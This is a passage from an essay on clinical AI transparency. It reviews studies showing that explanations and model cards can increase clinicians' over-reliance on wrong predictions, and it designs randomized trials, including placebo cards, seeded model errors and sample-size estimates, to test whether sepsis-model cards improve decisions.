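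The study shows how much damage a faulty model can do even when clinicians review every prediction, and that they can miss the fault despite being given an explanation. It can't show whether a model card would have helped, because the clinicians didn't get one. A card might have worked better than the explanation, since a bias affects a whole group of patients and a table of results by group could reveal it. But the developer would first have to test for the bias, and the clinician would have to remember the result when seeing a patient from that group.

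Incorrect AI results can also mislead clinicians who are experts in the task. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the results. The researchers suspect that radiologists follow wrong results more readily when they believe the system is more accurate. If so, a card that leads with an impressive AUROC could make over-reliance worse.

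#### Explanations that help and harm

Explanations can make people follow advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions and paid them for accuracy. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. (These figures are from the version on Chapman University's website, and another version has somewhat different ones.)

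On these figures, explanations improve decisions overall if the advice is right more than about 52% of the time. But they do so by increasing the model's influence, and they don't help students tell good advice from bad. A good card should instead make clinicians override more of the wrong outputs while leaving their responses to the right ones almost unchanged.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in Nature Medicine with nearly 800 participants, from members of the public to primary care physicians. Participants without medical training were more likely to trust a diagnosis of a skin condition when a language model explained it persuasively, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. Clinical training greatly weakened this effect but didn't remove it. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical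 Diagnosis*, the study also tested heat maps, similar images, and a prediction with only a confidence level. All four displays concern a single prediction, so the study doesn't show whether clinical training would also weaken the effect of information about the model itself.

#### Ten clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

Averages can hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had identified as similar.

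| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Appropriate reliance | Does not apply | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's predictions clearly improved accuracy. Adding explanations significantly raised participants' confidence, but the further gains in accuracy and appropriate reliance were too small to rule out chance. Some participants did worse with explanations than without. One went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%, while another dropped from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

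Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a participant relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own, or did not rely on it when its estimate was worse. This definition works even though the estimates are never exactly right. When shown explanations, participants relied too little on the model more than twice as often as they relied on it too much. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by following it more closely.

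A useful card for this model would therefore raise clinicians' trust in it, for example by stating the model's average error next to that of clinicians working alone. In the invented example, the useful card lowered trust. Whether a card should raise or lower trust depends on how well the model performs.

With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The participants also weren't trained to estimate age by eye, which may have made them readier to accept advice than they would be in their usual work. A trial of model cards needs many more clinicians and should report how much they differ from one another.

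#### What clinicians prefer and what they do

Clinicians say they want explanations, but their stated preferences are a poor guide to how explanations affect their behavior. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, more than 87% of participants said it was important to know how much each input contributes, both for the model overall and for single recommendations. However, Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study of prescribing that found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

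Researchers can also mistake clinicians' confidence for better decisions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians who treat kidney and obstetric patients were significantly more confident when they used an interactive tool, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate. The popularity of the first page of Model Facts with the Dutch participants is therefore not evidence that it would improve their decisions.

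Two reviews from 2026 suggest that these studies are typical. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the second gain was not significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians with more trust in AI accepted more of its recommendations, and that they often could not tell which were correct.

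### Three ways to read the evidence

The evidence so far gives reason to expect little from a full model card at the bedside, but no reason to give up on short warnings. The evidence that disclosure fails there comes from the physician survey, the unused sepsis advisor and the alerts at Duke, where a typical alert stayed open for 2.4 seconds. All of it concerns general facts, documents that people have to open, or pop-ups that they close at once. A short notice beside the score, such as "Blood count not back: this score is not yet reliable", avoids these problems, but apparently nobody has tested one.

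Disclosure may also work by informing the committees that decide whether to adopt a model. If a committee rejects a sepsis model because its card shows that antibiotic orders raise the score, it prevents every wrong alert the model would have produced, even though no clinician sees the card. Experiments on clinicians can't detect this benefit because they begin with a tool already in use.

The evidence for this view is indirect. Health systems told CHAI that its card was a useful starting point, and Epic improved its documents after an outside audit. But no study seems to have compared the choices committees make with and without a card. A committee that finds a fault in a model may have no practical alternative to buy, but it could still ask for a different threshold, send the alerts to someone else, or leave the model off.

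The remaining explanation, that nobody has done the right study, fits the literature best. It doesn't support cards, because the literature would look the same if cards were useless or if their performance figures led clinicians to trust wrong outputs. ONC likewise said it had no public evidence that anyone had used the source attributes. Better evidence would have to come from an experiment in which some clinicians or committees get a card and others don't.

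### A trial that would isolate the card's effect

The trial would use simulated cases, because researchers then know which outputs are wrong and no patient is at risk. All participants would see the same patients, scores and screens, and only the card would differ. The researchers would randomly assign nurses and doctors who work with sepsis alerts to three groups:

- The first group gets no card.
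- The second gets a placebo card of the same length and layout, with true facts that don't help with the decision, such as the model type and license.
- The third gets the real card, with the inputs, the patients, the missed cases and the warnings.

The placebo card shows whether any document, even an uninformative one, makes clinicians more careful or more trusting. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar control for explanations. The researchers randomly shuffled the inputs and their contributions, then showed clinicians the resulting meaningless explanations in 10 cases without telling them.

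Nobody in the trial should see per-patient explanations. Otherwise the researchers would have to randomize these too, to separate their effect from that of disclosure.

#### Choosing the wrong outputs

Each participant would judge 20 cases. The model would be right in 16, wrong in 2 for a reason that the real card covers, and wrong in 2 for a reason that card doesn't mention. The covered errors could be a low score before the blood count is back, or an alert triggered by an antibiotic order in a patient without sepsis. In the errors the card doesn't mention, the model might give an ordinary patient a low score for no visible reason.

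| Effect of the real card | Errors the card covers | Other errors | Right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It informs clinicians | More overrides | No change | No change |
| It makes them generally wary | More overrides | More overrides | More overrides |
| It reassures them | Fewer overrides | Fewer overrides | Fewer overrides |

Without the two kinds of error, the researchers could not tell whether clinicians had learned something from the card or just become more suspicious of the model.

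Participants should not know in advance that some outputs are wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) is a useful example of this design. The invitation told 46 physicians that they would evaluate a decision-support tool, but not that some of the tool's answers and citations were incorrect. The study collected 736 paired decisions.

In the card trial, clinicians should not have to record their own judgment before they see the score. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that doing so reduces over-reliance on the score, which would leave less for the card to improve. Random assignment makes the groups comparable without this step.

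#### Measures and numbers

The main outcome would be the share of correct decisions, reported separately for cases where the model's output was right and for cases with each kind of error. A panel of experienced clinicians would settle the correct decision for each case beforehand. The software would log who opened the card and for how long, and a few questions at the end would test understanding.

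The researchers can still ask about trust, but only after the last case, so that the questions don't influence the decisions. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust separately from whether people accepted or rejected a recommendation. Their 68 participants, 59 of them nurses, each judged 21 cases. Measuring the two separately in a trial of model cards would show whether trust and decision quality move in opposite directions, as they do in the invented example.

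To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 78% to 82% correct decisions, a trial would need about 1,570 independent decisions in each group. But decisions by the same clinician are correlated. With a modest correlation of 0.05, each group would need about 3,050 decisions, or about 153 clinicians making 20 decisions each. Three groups would need about 460 clinicians, which is feasible, since Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457.

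The researchers could show the card or notice directly on the screen to half of each group and put it behind a link for the other half. If the card improves decisions only when it is on the screen, the hospital has to put it there. If it doesn't improve decisions in either place, the problem is the card's content or the idea of using a card.

#### From simulated cases to wards and committees

If a card passes this test, researchers could run a trial of it in hospitals. They should assign whole wards rather than individual clinicians to receive the card, because colleagues on the same ward would share its contents. Suitable outcomes would be the time to antibiotics in patients with sepsis and the number of patients without sepsis who receive antibiotics.

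Death is the most important outcome but would be nearly impossible to use in a trial. If 15% of patients with sepsis die and the card lowers this to 14% (both figures are invented), a trial would need about 19,500 patients with sepsis in each group, even before allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward. The Boston-area test of Epic's model included 1,049 sepsis hospitalizations. If a smaller trial found no difference in deaths, that would be very weak evidence that the card had no effect on them.

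Hospital AI committees need their own experiment, which would be cheaper. Researchers could send the committees the same vendor documents for three sepsis models and also give half of them a full card for each model. One model would use antibiotic orders as an input, and another would have been tested without intensive care patients. The researchers would count how many committees noticed each problem and record whether they then rejected the model, approved it with a condition or approved it anyway. If 30% of committees spotted the antibiotic orders without a card and 70% did with one, around 25 committees in each group would be enough to detect the difference.
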